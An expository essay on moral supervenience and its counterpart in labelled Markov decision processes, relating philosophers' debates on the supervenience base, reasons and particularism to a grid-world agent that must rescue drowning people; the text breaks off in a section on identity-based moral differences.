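# Moral supervenience and the labelling of environment states

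## What moral supervenience is and what a labelled state is

Moral supervenience is the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one lie is permissible and another is not, the two must also differ in some other respect, such as the liar's intention or the lie's consequences. Philosophers have used the thesis to argue for and against theories of what moral facts are. The thesis has a counterpart in some formal models of decision-making, which attach labels such as "a person is drowning" to each state of an environment.

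The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Suppose a second act matched this one in every other respect: the sum, the method, the trust customers had placed in the manager, what the manager did with the money, and every consequence. It is hard to see how the second act could be right when the first was wrong. The wrongness seems to accompany those other features.

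That claim is about one act. The general thesis, which opens the entry, is that there can be no ethical difference between two possible actions or states of affairs without some natural difference between them. Philosophers disagree about what "natural" covers, so more neutral terms help. A *supervenes* on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The B-facts are the *base* and the A-facts are the supervening facts. Two things that are exactly alike in the base must therefore be exactly alike in whatever supervenes on it.

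Whether a property supervenes depends on the base chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the placement of every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, but it need not have the same author, and it will sell for much less at auction. So the arrangement of colours supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas, while authorship and price do not. Facts like authorship and price may still supervene on a wider base. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of a dollar bill, the shapes on the paper depend only on the ink, but whether the bill is genuine depends on who printed it and where.

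The word "cannot" in the definition also matters, because a supervenience claim covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Suppose every dishonest bank manager in history had been left-handed and every honest one right-handed. No two managers would ever have differed in honesty without differing in handedness, but honesty still would not supervene on handedness, because an honest left-handed manager is possible. The weak, strong and global versions of the thesis come from different choices about how wide a range of possibilities to cover.

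### Covariation without explanation

Supervenience is reflexive, meaning that any set of properties supervenes on itself, since there can be no difference in A without a difference in A. It is transitive, so if A supervenes on B and B on C, then A supervenes on C. It is also non-symmetric, so it sometimes runs in both directions and sometimes in only one. The volume and surface area of perfect spheres supervene on each other. The mental may supervene on the physical, but the physical does not supervene on the mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which differ physically but are mentally alike because neither has any mental properties. Moral supervenience also seems to run in only one direction, since two acts can be equally wrong and have almost nothing else in common.

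Most people who make a supervenience claim intend a one-way dependence, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends reading such claims as if they ended with "and not vice versa". For a time, philosophers in ethics and metaphysics used "supervenience" to mean an asymmetric dependence relation, but under the definition that is now standard, the asymmetry is an extra claim.

Supervenience also differs from explanation, the relation that "because" expresses, since everything supervenes on itself but nothing is the case because it is itself the case. Necessary truths even supervene on things unrelated to them. Whether 2 + 2 = 4 cannot vary at all, so it cannot vary without a difference in the colour of somebody's T-shirt. Arithmetic therefore supervenes on the colour of the T-shirt, which explains nothing about arithmetic. In a passage quoted in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*,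 Jaegwon Kim, who did as much as anyone to develop the notion, came to call supervenience a "surface" relation, a pattern of variation that suggests some deeper dependence behind it. Simon Blackburn found supervenience mostly uninteresting in itself and added that "what is interesting is the reason why it holds."

So a reader who agrees about the bank manager has accepted a pattern, and has not yet taken any view on what produces it.

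### How the idea got its name

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, asserted a supervenience thesis without using the word. He asked what people are defending when they insist that value is "objective". If "better" simply meant "more favoured in the struggle for existence", he wrote, value would be as objective as anything could be. But a type of creature that was better under one set of natural laws would be worse under another, and Moore thought that the defenders of objectivity would object to this just as strongly as to a subjective view. He concluded that they really want goodness to be *intrinsic*, meaning that whether a thing is good, and how good it is, depends solely on its own intrinsic nature. It follows that the same thing cannot be good in some circumstances and not in others. The supervenience thesis also follows, since if two things are exactly alike, one cannot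 be good and the other not.

Moore's base leaves out a thing's surroundings, and his claim covers only goodness and beauty. Right and wrong, on his account of what their defenders mean, need only stand in a fixed relation to some intrinsic value. The embezzlement case therefore does not quite fit Moore's claim, because it concerns wrongness and its base includes the customers' trust and the long-run consequences.

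Thirty years later, R. M. Hare named this idea "supervenience" and included circumstances among the things held fixed. In a passage from his 1952 book, quoted by Fan (2016) in *A Modal Logic of Supervenience*, Hare wrote that one cannot say that St. Francis was a good man and also maintain that another man might have been in precisely the same circumstances, behaved in exactly the same way, and differed only in not being good. Hare framed this as a limit on what a speaker can say without contradiction, and he called supervenience a characteristic of the word "good". Fan reports that Kim preferred to speak of a relation between the property of being a good man and properties such as character and behaviour. Philosophers still disagree about whether supervenience is fundamentally a rule for moral judgements or a fact about moral properties.

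Claims of this type have been called "ethical supervenience theses" since Hare, although he did not claim to have coined the term. In 1984 he recalled that people in Oxford were already using it in the 1940s, but did not recall who used it or in what context. Lloyd Morgan applied "supervene" to emergent properties in 1923, but he used it in the everyday sense of something additional that turns up unpredictably, which is close to the opposite of the modern meaning.

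Donald Davidson then brought the word into the philosophy of mind in 1970. He denied that laws connect the mental with the physical, but held that two events alike in every physical respect could not differ in a mental one. This seemed to let the mental depend on the physical without being reducible to it. A large literature followed, in which Kim, Terence Horgan, David Lewis and others distinguished the many versions of the thesis. Enthusiasm declined in the early 2000s, as more philosophers came to doubt that any claim about what can and cannot vary would capture what it is for one fact to hold in virtue of another.

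Davidson's formulation translates directly into symbols. Vogelstein, Vogelstein and Priebe (2009), in *Are mental properties supervenient on brain properties?*, write it as *m* ≠ *m′* ⟹ *b* ≠ *b′*, meaning that if two minds differ, so do their brains. This implies that some deterministic function maps each brain to its mind. It does not imply that each mind has only one possible brain, that brains cause minds, or that the two are identical. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) derives the function in general form. Collect all the pairs (*x*, *y*) of a base condition and the supervening condition that accompanies it. Supervenience forbids two pairs (*x*, *y*₁) and (*x*, *y*₂) with *y*₁ ≠ *y*₂, so the pairs form a function, which is by definition a relation in which no *x* has two different partners.

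Van Benthem (2026) states the most useful version of supervenience for this report in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, where the examples include the moral and factual aspects of a scenario. Let *X* be a set of variables and *y* a further variable. If two states agree on *y* whenever they agree on everything in *X*, then there is a function *F* that gives the value of *y* from the values of *X*. *F* may be only a long look-up table for one model. Whether it can be written as a single formula that works across many models is a separate, harder question.

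### States, decision processes and labels

In the models discussed here, a *state* assigns a value to every variable that the model uses to describe its environment at one time. A state is complete only with respect to those variables, and there may be any number of things for which the model has no variable.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) defines a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, as a tuple (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *γ*). *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the environment moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for that step. The discount factor *γ* sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the environment reached that state. A *policy*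 assigns an action to each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries to find, by trial and error, a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

Nothing in the tuple marks any state as morally special. A *labelled MDP* adds two components, written *AP* and *L* in Dargasz's (2025) *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. *AP* is a set of atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false in a given state. *L* is the labelling function, *L*: *S* → 2^*AP*, where 2^*AP* is the set of all subsets of *AP*. It takes a state and returns the set of propositions that hold in it.

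Baum and colleagues apply this to a small grid world with solid ground to the north and south, a narrow bridge between them, and water everywhere else. An agent starts at a random spot on the northern shore and has to deliver a package to a random spot on the southern shore as fast as it can. It can move one field in any of the four compass directions, stand idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent field of water. Other people wander the map aimlessly. Occasionally one of them falls off the bridge, and if the agent steps onto a bridge field where someone is standing, that person falls into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the agent pulls them out.

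The example has two morally relevant propositions. *B* is true when a person is on the bridge, and *D* is true when a person is drowning. With *AP* = {*B*, *D*} there are four possible label sets. Under ∅ the agent can continue its delivery. Under {*D*} Baum and colleagues expect it to interrupt the delivery and rescue the person. Under {*B*} they expect it to wait if the shortest route runs through the person on the bridge. The set {*B*, *D*} is difficult because one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, in the way of the rescue.

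For the labels to track these facts, the state has to include the people. In Dargasz's version it consists of the agent's position together with a status for each person, which can be that person's own position and the time they can still stay afloat. A few states with two people in the world, made up for illustration, look like this:

| State | Agent | First person | Second person | *L*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
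| *s*₁ | north shore | south shore | south shore | ∅ |
| *s*₂ | south shore | south shore | south shore | ∅ |
| *s*₃ | north shore | bridge | south shore | {*B*} |
| *s*₄ | north shore | water, 5 steps left | south shore | {*D*} |
| *s*₅ | north shore | water, 1 step left | south shore | {*D*} |
| *s*₆ | north shore | bridge | water, 5 steps left | {*B*, *D*} |

States *s*₄ and *s*₅ have the same label although one is far more urgent than the other. Sharing of this kind is unavoidable because there are far more states than label sets. On a tiny map with ten dry fields, ten fields of water and five steps before drowning, each person has 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 possible statuses. Two people and an agent on dry land therefore make 60 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 states, if they may occupy the same field and nobody has drowned yet, but there are only four label sets.

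### What the labelling function guarantees

Dargasz uses the philosophers' word for the link between the people and the labels: morally relevant facts "supervene on their statuses", in the sense that the statuses determine what the labelling function returns. The correspondence with the definition of supervenience is exact. Because *L* is a function, for any two states *s* and *t*,

*s* = *t* ⟹ *L*(*s*) = *L*(*t*), or equivalently *L*(*s*) ≠ *L*(*t*) ⟹ *s* ≠ *t*.

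The second form, that labels cannot differ unless states do, is the definition of supervenience with labels as the supervening facts and states as the base. The converse, that different states have different labels, fails for *s*₄ and *s*₅, which share a label, just as two wrong acts can differ in other ways. *L* has a value for every member of *S*, including states that the agent never visits, so supervenience holds across everything that is possible in the model.

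Supervenience on the whole state holds in every labelled MDP, however badly the labels were chosen. A modeller could assign one of the four label sets to each of the 36,000 states by rolling a die. The labels would be useless, but they would still supervene on the states. Supervenience holds for all 4^36,000 possible labellings, so it is no evidence that a labelling is any good.

Supervenience on only *part* of the state is a stronger condition, and a modeller can fail to meet it. Dargasz's remark is of this stronger kind. It amounts to saying that two states with the same people in the same condition have the same labels, wherever the agent is. In van Benthem's terms, *X* is the set of statuses and *y* is the label. Suppose a modeller instead wrote an *L* that includes *D* only when the agent is close enough to help. The label would still be a function of the state, but it would change with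 the agent's position while the drowning person's situation stayed the same, so the labels would no longer supervene on the statuses. The modeller can check for this inside the model by comparing states that differ only in where the agent is.

No such check is available for the state as a whole, because a failure would require one state to have two different label sets, and a function cannot assign both. The failure shows only against a finer description of the situation. *Emergence Explained* gives an example with five bits, where the lower-level description contains a statement about every bit except the third. Switching the third bit leaves the truth value of every lower-level statement unchanged but changes whether an even number of bits are on. Evenness therefore does not supervene on that description, though it does supervene on all five bits.

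The general case works the same way. Let *W* be a set of situations described in more detail than the model records, let *f*(*w*) be the state that the model assigns to situation *w*, and let *M*(*w*) be the set of propositions in *AP* that are true in *w*. A labelling *L* is correct when *L*(*f*(*w*)) = *M*(*w*) for every *w* in *W*. Suppose that the model assigns the same state to two situations *w* and *v*, but *M*(*w*) ≠ *M*(*v*). Any labelling gives both situations the same set of propositions, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

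In the bridge world, for example, Dargasz first sets out the delivery task with nobody else on the map, so the agent's position is the entire state. If people were added and the state still contained only the agent's position, the agent could be at the northern end of the bridge with a person drowning beside it, or in the same place with nobody in the water. Both situations would have the same state and therefore the same label. Dargasz adds the people's statuses to the state so that the reward function can respond to rescues, and the labelling function needs them for the same reason.

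A pair like this is not a counterexample to moral supervenience. The two situations differ, because somebody is in the water in only one of them, but the state was too coarse to record that difference. A counterexample would be two situations that were alike under every description of the base, however fine, and still morally different. A labelled MDP could not represent such a pair, because one state would need two label sets.

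## Deciding what the labels stand for

In the bridge world, the state determines whether *B* and *D* are true, but neither proposition is about right, wrong or what anyone ought to do. How the labelling relates to moral supervenience therefore depends on the kind of fact a label stands for.

Take *s*₄, in which one person is in the water with five steps left and nobody is on the bridge. A modeller could attach any of these labels to it:

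- "A person is drowning." This is a morally relevant fact. It bears on what the agent ought to do, but someone could establish it without making a moral judgement.
- "There is a reason to rescue someone." This is a contributory moral fact. It counts towards a final assessment that other considerations may still change.
- "The agent is required to rescue someone." This is a verdict, the final assessment itself.

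Dargasz uses the first kind. *B* and *D* are morally relevant facts, and Dargasz describes these facts as supervening on people's statuses. Reasons come in a step later. Baum and colleagues write that some of the labels "might then qualify" as normative reasons, and they add default rules, which hold unless a higher-priority rule defeats them. The verdict follows from these rules, one of which leads from *B* to waiting in front of the bridge and another from *D* to rescuing.

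Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. Dargasz lists four positions: that the fact is appropriate to consider in deliberation, that it can determine whether an act is required or permitted, that it is related in some way to a good or valuable end, and that the question has no informative answer. A modeller who stops at *D* does not have to choose among them.

### Drowning is a descriptive matter

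The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Frank Jackson that starts from a distinction between two sorts of predicate. Evaluative predicates include "is right" and "is virtuous", and descriptive ones include "is round" and "is a badger". Some words, such as "cruel", seem to do both jobs, but "is drowning" belongs with the badgers. In the bridge world its condition needs no moral vocabulary at all:

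*D* ∈ *L*(*s*) if and only if, in *s*, at least one person is in the water and has time left.

J. L. Mackie argued that there are no moral properties, so he could not have accepted a claim that some acts really are wrong. He could still have accepted this formula and everything that follows from it, including the supervenience of *D* on people's statuses.

The metaethical thesis concerns reasons, values and verdicts, and the supervenience of *D* does not settle whether it is true. Suppose two situations are alike in every non-moral respect and the model represents both as *s*₄, but the agent is required to rescue the drowning person in only one of them. Moral supervenience would fail, yet *D* would be true in both situations and would still supervene on the statuses. A critic who rejects moral supervenience can therefore accept Dargasz's sentence, and a modeller cannot cite that sentence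 in support of moral supervenience.

The moral judgement in this part of the model is made in choosing *AP*, the list of propositions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is morally relevant, while the doctors' average height of 179 cm is not. A modeller who puts *D* on the list and leaves out the colour of people's hats makes this kind of judgement once for the whole model. The function *L* then returns the propositions on the list that are true in each state, but does not indicate whether *D* matters.

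Dargasz wants an agent whose design does not presuppose that one family of ethical theories is correct. This division helps because the labels contain no moral verdicts, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about *L* in every state even if they disagree about what the agent should do there.

### What a yes-or-no label can carry

Knoks and Slavkovik sort normative vocabulary into four main classes:

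| Class | Examples | What it applies to | Comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | required, permissible, wrong | actions | no |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better than | actions or outcomes, or comparisons between them | yes |
| Fittingness | justified, warranted, appropriate | an agent's responses | no |
| Reason-related | a reason for, a reason against | the relation between a fact and an action | yes |

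Deontic categories suit yes-or-no labels best because each action open to an agent is either right or wrong, never neutral. The bridge agent has six actions, so six propositions of the form "this action is permissible" would fully record permissibility in a state. They would also show which action, if any, is required, since an action is required when it is the only permissible one.

Evaluative categories take more work to represent because "better than" is a comparison. Six actions form 30 ordered pairs, so a modeller could add 30 propositions of the form "this action is better than that one". The agent could work out a ranking from these, but not how much better the best action was than the next. That requires numbers, which a reward function supplies. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest reading a positive reward as an amount of goodness and a negative one as an amount of badness.

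But they find it strange that a single reward allows only one respect in which an action can be good or bad. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but bad for the smoker's health, and going for a run is uncomfortable but good for health. One number cannot represent these considerations separately. Dargasz's first suggestion for a moral reward has the same limitation: −1 when the agent pushes somebody into the water, +1 when everybody has been rescued and 0 otherwise. Before discounting, an agent that pushes someone in and then pulls them out gets a total of 0, the same as an agent that never met anybody. The label set {*B*, *D*} keeps the two considerations separate but gives neither of them any weight.

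The same goes for reasons, which philosophers widely agree can be stronger or weaker. A label can show that there is a reason to rescue, but the strength of that reason has to be represented elsewhere. A modeller could split *D* into five labels, one for each number of steps the person has left, and so distinguish *s*₄ from *s*₅. Baum and colleagues instead rank the rule for rescuing above the rule for waiting. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a fixed ranking of values in another system because the relative importance of two moral factors may reverse between situations, and the criticism seems to apply here too. Dargasz mentions several factors that could affect whether the person on the bridge or the person in the water should take priority: how likely the push is, how much harm it would do, and the chance of a rescue that harms nobody. All of these come in degrees, and the set {*B*, *D*} includes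 none of them.

Fittingness depends on whether an agent responds to a situation in the right way and for the right reasons. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, a person who donates because people are dying responds fittingly, but a person who donates to the same place because most doctors have brown eyes does not. Two agents in *s*₄ could likewise carry out the same rescue for different reasons. A state made up of positions and survival times is identical for both, so no labelling of such states can distinguish them.

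### Overall and contributory labels

Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish *overall* categories, which give the final assessment of a situation based on all its relevant features, from *contributory* ones, which count towards that assessment without determining it. "Required" is clearly overall, and "a reason for" is clearly contributory. How the distinction applies to the four classes is less settled. For instance, most theorists accept that an act can be good in one respect and bad in another, but few accept that it can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

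Their illustration adapts a case of Peter Singer's. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child, but you cannot do both. You are required to save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though the child's danger outweighs it, and it helps explain why you feel you should apologise afterwards. A model that labelled this situation only with "saving the child is required" would give the same label to a situation in which you had promised nothing, so nothing in the model would explain the apology.

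Contributory labels also help explain why a verdict holds. If somebody asks why rescue is required, a good answer is that a person is drowning. If they then ask why drowning is a reason for rescue, Knoks and Slavkovik think the answer has to come from a substantive moral theory. It might be that letting someone drown has bad consequences or fails to respect their dignity. The labels and rules of the bridge world provide an answer only to the first question, and a theory-neutral design can hardly provide one to the second.

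### The features that make an act wrong

A verdict can supervene on the whole state even if only some features of the state help to make it true. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *particularism* (roughly, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles), distinguishes these features from the full supervenience base. As Strandberg reports in *Particularism and Supervenience*, Dancy takes the supervenience base of an act's wrongness to be all the act's non-moral features, and the *resultance base* to be only those that make the act wrong.

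The embezzling bank manager's act had thousands of features, including the weather that day. We hold all of them fixed to guarantee that a second act is also wrong, but the manager's act was wrong because it was dishonest, not because of the weather. Similarly, the state *s*₄ includes the agent's position and a second person who is safe on the south shore. If the agent is required to attempt a rescue, that is because the first person is drowning, and the second person's location is not part of the reason.

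Supervenience and resultance also generalise differently. A situation that matches *s*₄ in every respect must have the same verdict, but one that matches it only in the resultance base need not. In *On Moral Properties* Dancy argues that when an act is right because of certain properties, other acts with those properties may not be right, since they may have further properties that act as "defeaters". Somebody is drowning in *s*₆ too, but a person on the bridge blocks the way, and it is much less obvious what the agent should do.

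Strandberg accepts that supervenience on all the non-moral features does not pick out what makes an act wrong, but finds resultance uninformative because Dancy explains it with words like "make", "because" and "in virtue of", which themselves need explaining. Strandberg instead proposes a more specific form of supervenience. Whenever an act has a moral property, it has some set *G* of non-moral properties such that anything with *G* must have the moral property too, and no smaller part of *G* guarantees it. A further clause rules out the same relation in the reverse direction. The weather is not part of *G* because the other features guarantee the moral property without it.

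The two accounts diverge over background conditions. Suppose the agent is required to rescue the person only if it can reach them in time. Strandberg's *G* then has to include the agent's ability to get there, since drowning alone does not guarantee the verdict. Dancy would presumably call that ability an *enabler*, a feature that allows another feature to count but does not itself count. Strandberg replies that the difference between the two kinds of feature depends largely on what is useful to mention when we explain a verdict. Whoever is right, a modeller who labels states with reasons or verdicts has to make *L* depend on enablers as well, while one who only wants *D* can ignore them.

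### When the same feature counts the other way

Dancy's best-known argument for particularism goes further by appealing to *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be no reason at all in another, and may count against the act in a third. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humour of a remark is often a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. A receptive audience can enable the humour to count as a reason, and a needlessly sombre mood can intensify that reason.

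This is a serious problem for a label that always has the same moral weight. Giving pleasure usually seems to count in an act's favour, but in a case Strandberg discusses, where the act is a punishment and the people watching enjoy it, their pleasure may count against it. Let *P* be the label "this act gives somebody pleasure" and *Q* the label "this act is a punishment", and suppose someone judges the overall support for four acts as follows. The numbers are made up for illustration.

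| Labels | Judged support | Support if *P* always adds 1 and *Q* always adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {*P*} | 1 | 1 |
| {*Q*} | 3 | 3 |
| {*P*, *Q*} | 2 | 4 |

Pleasure raises the support from 0 to 1 when there is no punishment, but lowers it from 3 to 2 when there is one. A constant weight for *P* would therefore have to be both 1 and −1. Changing the weight of *Q* does not help, because *Q* is the same on both sides of each comparison.

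The example is consistent with supervenience because, as Strandberg points out, the acts in which pleasure counts differently also differ in another non-moral property, namely whether they are punishments. *P* can still label a fact, since the crowd's pleasure is the same fact whichever way it counts. But we can't infer from the label that the fact makes the same contribution in every act.

A defender of fixed weights can get the right total by adding a label. Let *R* be true exactly when *P* and *Q* both are, and give it a weight of −2. The fourth row then comes to 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, as it should. On this description, the pleasure still counts in favour of the punishment, but the crowd's relish at another person's suffering outweighs it. Alternatively, the modeller can split *P* into "pleasure at a punishment", with a weight of −1, and "other pleasure", with a weight of 1, which also gives 2.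 We cannot tell from the totals alone whether the pleasure counts against the punishment or is outweighed by something else.

Splitting *P* is a small version of a reply that several *generalists*, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, have made to Dancy. They say that what the holist calls a reason is only part of the "whole" reason, which also includes the enablers and the absence of defeaters. The label *D* in the bridge world is already an example, because being unable to get out safely is part of what "drowning" means. The label "a person is in the water" leaves that condition out. The two labels would always agree in Dargasz's version, where nobody can get out of the water unaided, but if some people could swim, being in the water would only sometimes be a reason for a rescue.

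The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, notes a worry that applies to this reply. If reasons are large complexes of facts, the same reason will seldom recur. In the extreme case, a modeller could give each of the 36,000 states in the small map its own label and weight. Fixed weights would then fit any set of judgements, and a weight learned in one state would be no guide to any other.

Other generalists accept holism but deny that it leads to particularism, because context may affect reasons in a pattern that can be written down. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. This view is holist because whether happiness counts depends on context, but a rule determines when it counts. Morality as a whole may or may not have such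 rules, but the rule in the punishment case can be stated in one line.

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) separates two particularist claims. The first is that no one can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, and the second is that no one can state in finite terms how the reasons in a situation combine into a verdict. Berker argues that the second claim, combined with holism, leaves the particularist with no clear notion of a reason. To call something a reason is to say that it "counts in favour" of an act, and it is hard to see what this means if no one can state how it affects the verdict. In a model with only the labels *B* and *D*, any rule from label sets to verdicts would fit in a four-row table. A particularist would therefore have to object to the short list of labels, arguing that no such list could include everything that might turn out to matter.

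Some positions fall in between. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, distinguishes a strong holism, on which no reason is invariant, from a weak one that allows some invariant reasons. Crisp objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate, and finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity gives the name *weak particularism* to a similar view, that only some considerations vary in the direction in which they count. Cullity adds that defenders of this view cannot appeal to a holism that covers every reason.

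If that is right, a modeller has to check the labels one at a time. It is hard to think of a case where someone's drowning would count against rescuing them, so a fixed direction for *D* looks fairly safe. A fixed direction for *B* is more doubtful. A person on the bridge is normally a reason for the agent to stay off it, but if the bridge were on fire and the person were trapped, their presence would be a reason to go onto it. An agent whose state did not include the fire could not tell the two cases apart.

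## Deciding what the state must contain

The second embezzlement had to match the first in every other respect. Metaethicists call these respects the base, and they must specify what it includes before they can state moral supervenience precisely. A modeller must similarly decide what the state must contain, as the case of the burning bridge shows.

### Natural and non-moral bases

Most philosophers who state the thesis choose natural properties as the base, and the leading account of "natural" covers whatever science could discover. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, objects that facts about an afterlife could give people reasons for action. Two worlds might match in everything science could discover, although only one has an afterlife for its inhabitants. If those inhabitants have reasons that people in the other world lack, the worlds differ normatively without differing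 naturally.

The objection requires only that an afterlife be possible, since a supervenience thesis covers everything possible, and that the supernatural facts could have been otherwise. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, notes that a theist can keep the natural base by holding that God exists necessarily and has the same character in every world, because no two worlds then differ in whether God exists or what he is like. Zeus is a better example. If Zeus exists in some possible worlds and not in others, two worlds could differ only in what he does to the other gods, and that might matter morally. The only reason McPherson can think of for calling Zeus impossible is that a necessary God exists whose nature rules Zeus out.

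An obvious response is to widen the base to all non-moral properties, natural or not. The base then includes Zeus's doings, but Nicholas Sturgeon raises another worry. Suppose that goodness is the same property as pleasantness, and that pleasantness is a fundamental feature of the world that nothing else fixes, not even brain activity. Then two worlds that are exactly alike except that one contains more pleasure differ in goodness. But because pleasantness is the same property as goodness, it is a moral property and does not belong to the non-moral base. The two worlds therefore differ morally without differing in the base.

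The example needs both assumptions. If brain activity fixed how much pleasure there was, the two worlds would also differ in brain activity, which is a non-moral difference. Ridge grants that identifying goodness with pleasantness may not be very plausible. But someone could hold that view without misunderstanding the word "good", which is a problem for anyone who presents supervenience as a truism that all sides accept.

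### All properties, or all describable ones

Including every property in the state removes the problem, but it makes the supervenience thesis trivially true, because a moral difference is itself a difference in properties. The same thing can happen in a model. If a modeller adds a variable "the last act was wrong" to the state and writes an *L* that copies it, the labelling supervenes on the state but depends only on that variable.

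Frank Jackson's distinction between evaluative and descriptive predicates is another way to draw the line. Jackson holds that if two situations are alike in every property that descriptive predicates pick out, the same evaluative predicates apply to both. (He uses this thesis to argue that ethical properties are descriptive ones.) Sturgeon's two worlds are not a counterexample, because "is pleasant" is a descriptive predicate even if the property it picks out is also goodness. Supernatural beings need not be a problem either, since supernatural properties can be counted as descriptive along with natural ones, as McNaughton and Rawling do, for instance, in *Naturalism and Normativity*.

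But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a language like ours has limited expressive power, two situations may differ ethically without differing in any way its descriptive predicates can express. Suppose the only descriptive words in a language were "land", "bridge" and "water". Its speakers could not describe the difference between a person in a warm shallow pool and a person under ice, though only the second needs help. We could count any predicate that some richer language might contain, but then somebody would have to sort the new predicates into descriptive and evaluative ones, and we have no list of them.

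Philosophers disagree even about which of our existing words are evaluative. The encyclopedia mentions the view that evaluation may belong to whole speech acts rather than to the meanings of predicates. For example, "It's round" can be praise for a wheel or a complaint about a table that was supposed to be square. If evaluation generally works this way, predicates don't divide into evaluative and non-evaluative ones.

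### A base that everyone can accept

Sturgeon concludes that supervenience theses are "parochial". Philosophers who seem to agree about supervenience accept different theses, each for reasons that come from their own theory. Sturgeon, for example, thinks the ethical supervenes on the natural, but his reason is ethical naturalism, which a theist who rejects naturalism can't appeal to. Väyrynen, in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, reaches a similar result about the stronger claim that evaluative facts hold solely in virtue of natural ones. People with very different outlooks accept that claim, but Väyrynen argues that no adequate justification for it uses only premises that more or less all of them could share.

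Ridge repairs the thesis by joining two of the candidates, so that two worlds cannot differ in their normative properties without differing in either their non-normative or their descriptive properties. The worlds with and without an afterlife differ non-normatively, and Sturgeon's pair differ descriptively. Ridge argues that nobody has grounds for rejecting the joint thesis. Only descriptivists, who think that normative properties are descriptive properties, have a reason to reject the non-normative base, and they trivially accept the descriptive one. People who think no workable line can be drawn between normative and descriptive predicates are not descriptivists, so they have no reason to reject the non-normative base.

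McPherson replies that one person could reject both. A reductive naturalist might identify goodness with pleasantness, and so reject the non-normative base for Sturgeon's reason. They might also think that Jackson's attempt to define the descriptive fails. In *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, Roberts (2018) agrees with McPherson. McPherson's reply seems right, since a philosopher can believe that two properties are identical without having a theory of how to classify predicates.

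McPherson's own repair starts from the non-naturalist's claim that ethical properties are *sui generis*, meaning that they are neither reducible to nor continuous with other kinds of property. A property is *ethically involving* if it is a sui generis ethical property or if its definition must mention one. Every other property is a *base property*. The thesis is that no two possible worlds are alike in all base respects but different in ethical respects.

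The clause about definitions excludes made-up properties, such as being either tall or evil, that might otherwise count as part of the base. If two short people were exactly alike except that one was evil, only the evil one would have this property. With the property included, they would differ in the base as well as in evil, and supervenience would again hold trivially.

For a naturalist, no ethical property is sui generis, so all ethical properties are base properties and supervene on themselves. Sturgeon's two worlds therefore differ in their base properties, because pleasantness is one of them. For a non-naturalist, the thesis is substantial because it connects ethical properties with a base that excludes them. McPherson considers the complaint that the thesis is a gimmick that strings together what each side already believed. He answers that somebody undecided between naturalism and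 non-naturalism should still be confident of it. That answer is fair, but it means that only the non-naturalist has accepted anything substantial.

Another objection concerns two worlds that are alike except that one contains an essentially good being. The worlds seem to differ only ethically. McPherson replies that a good being must have certain dispositions, such as a readiness to help and a reluctance to harm, and that these are base properties. Any world with the same base properties would contain a being with the same dispositions, and that being would also be good.

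McPherson's base is so large that the thesis allows the moral character of a genocide to depend on the location of a single atom on Mars. McPherson does not narrow the base, because deciding which properties are relevant would be substantive ethics, and people disagree about that far more than they disagree about supervenience. Roberts similarly leaves open the possibility that the whole collection of base properties of the world around an act necessitates its moral property.

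A modeller does not have this option, because no state can include the whole world. Anyone who wants labels for reasons or verdicts therefore has to decide which features might bear on them, and that is a substantive ethical decision. For labels such as *B* and *D*, the state needs only what settles whether someone is on the bridge or drowning, so the modeller can leave out Zeus and the nature of pleasure. A model also has to label correctly only the situations that the modeller means it to cover, whereas the philosophers' thesis concerns every possible situation.

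### Who someone is and what they are like

Suppose someone claims that Brenda may keep a wallet she found in the street, but that Sam, who found one in exactly the same way, must hand his in. When asked what the difference is, they say that Brenda is Brenda. This is a difference of a sort, and if the base may include it, the claim is consistent with supervenience.

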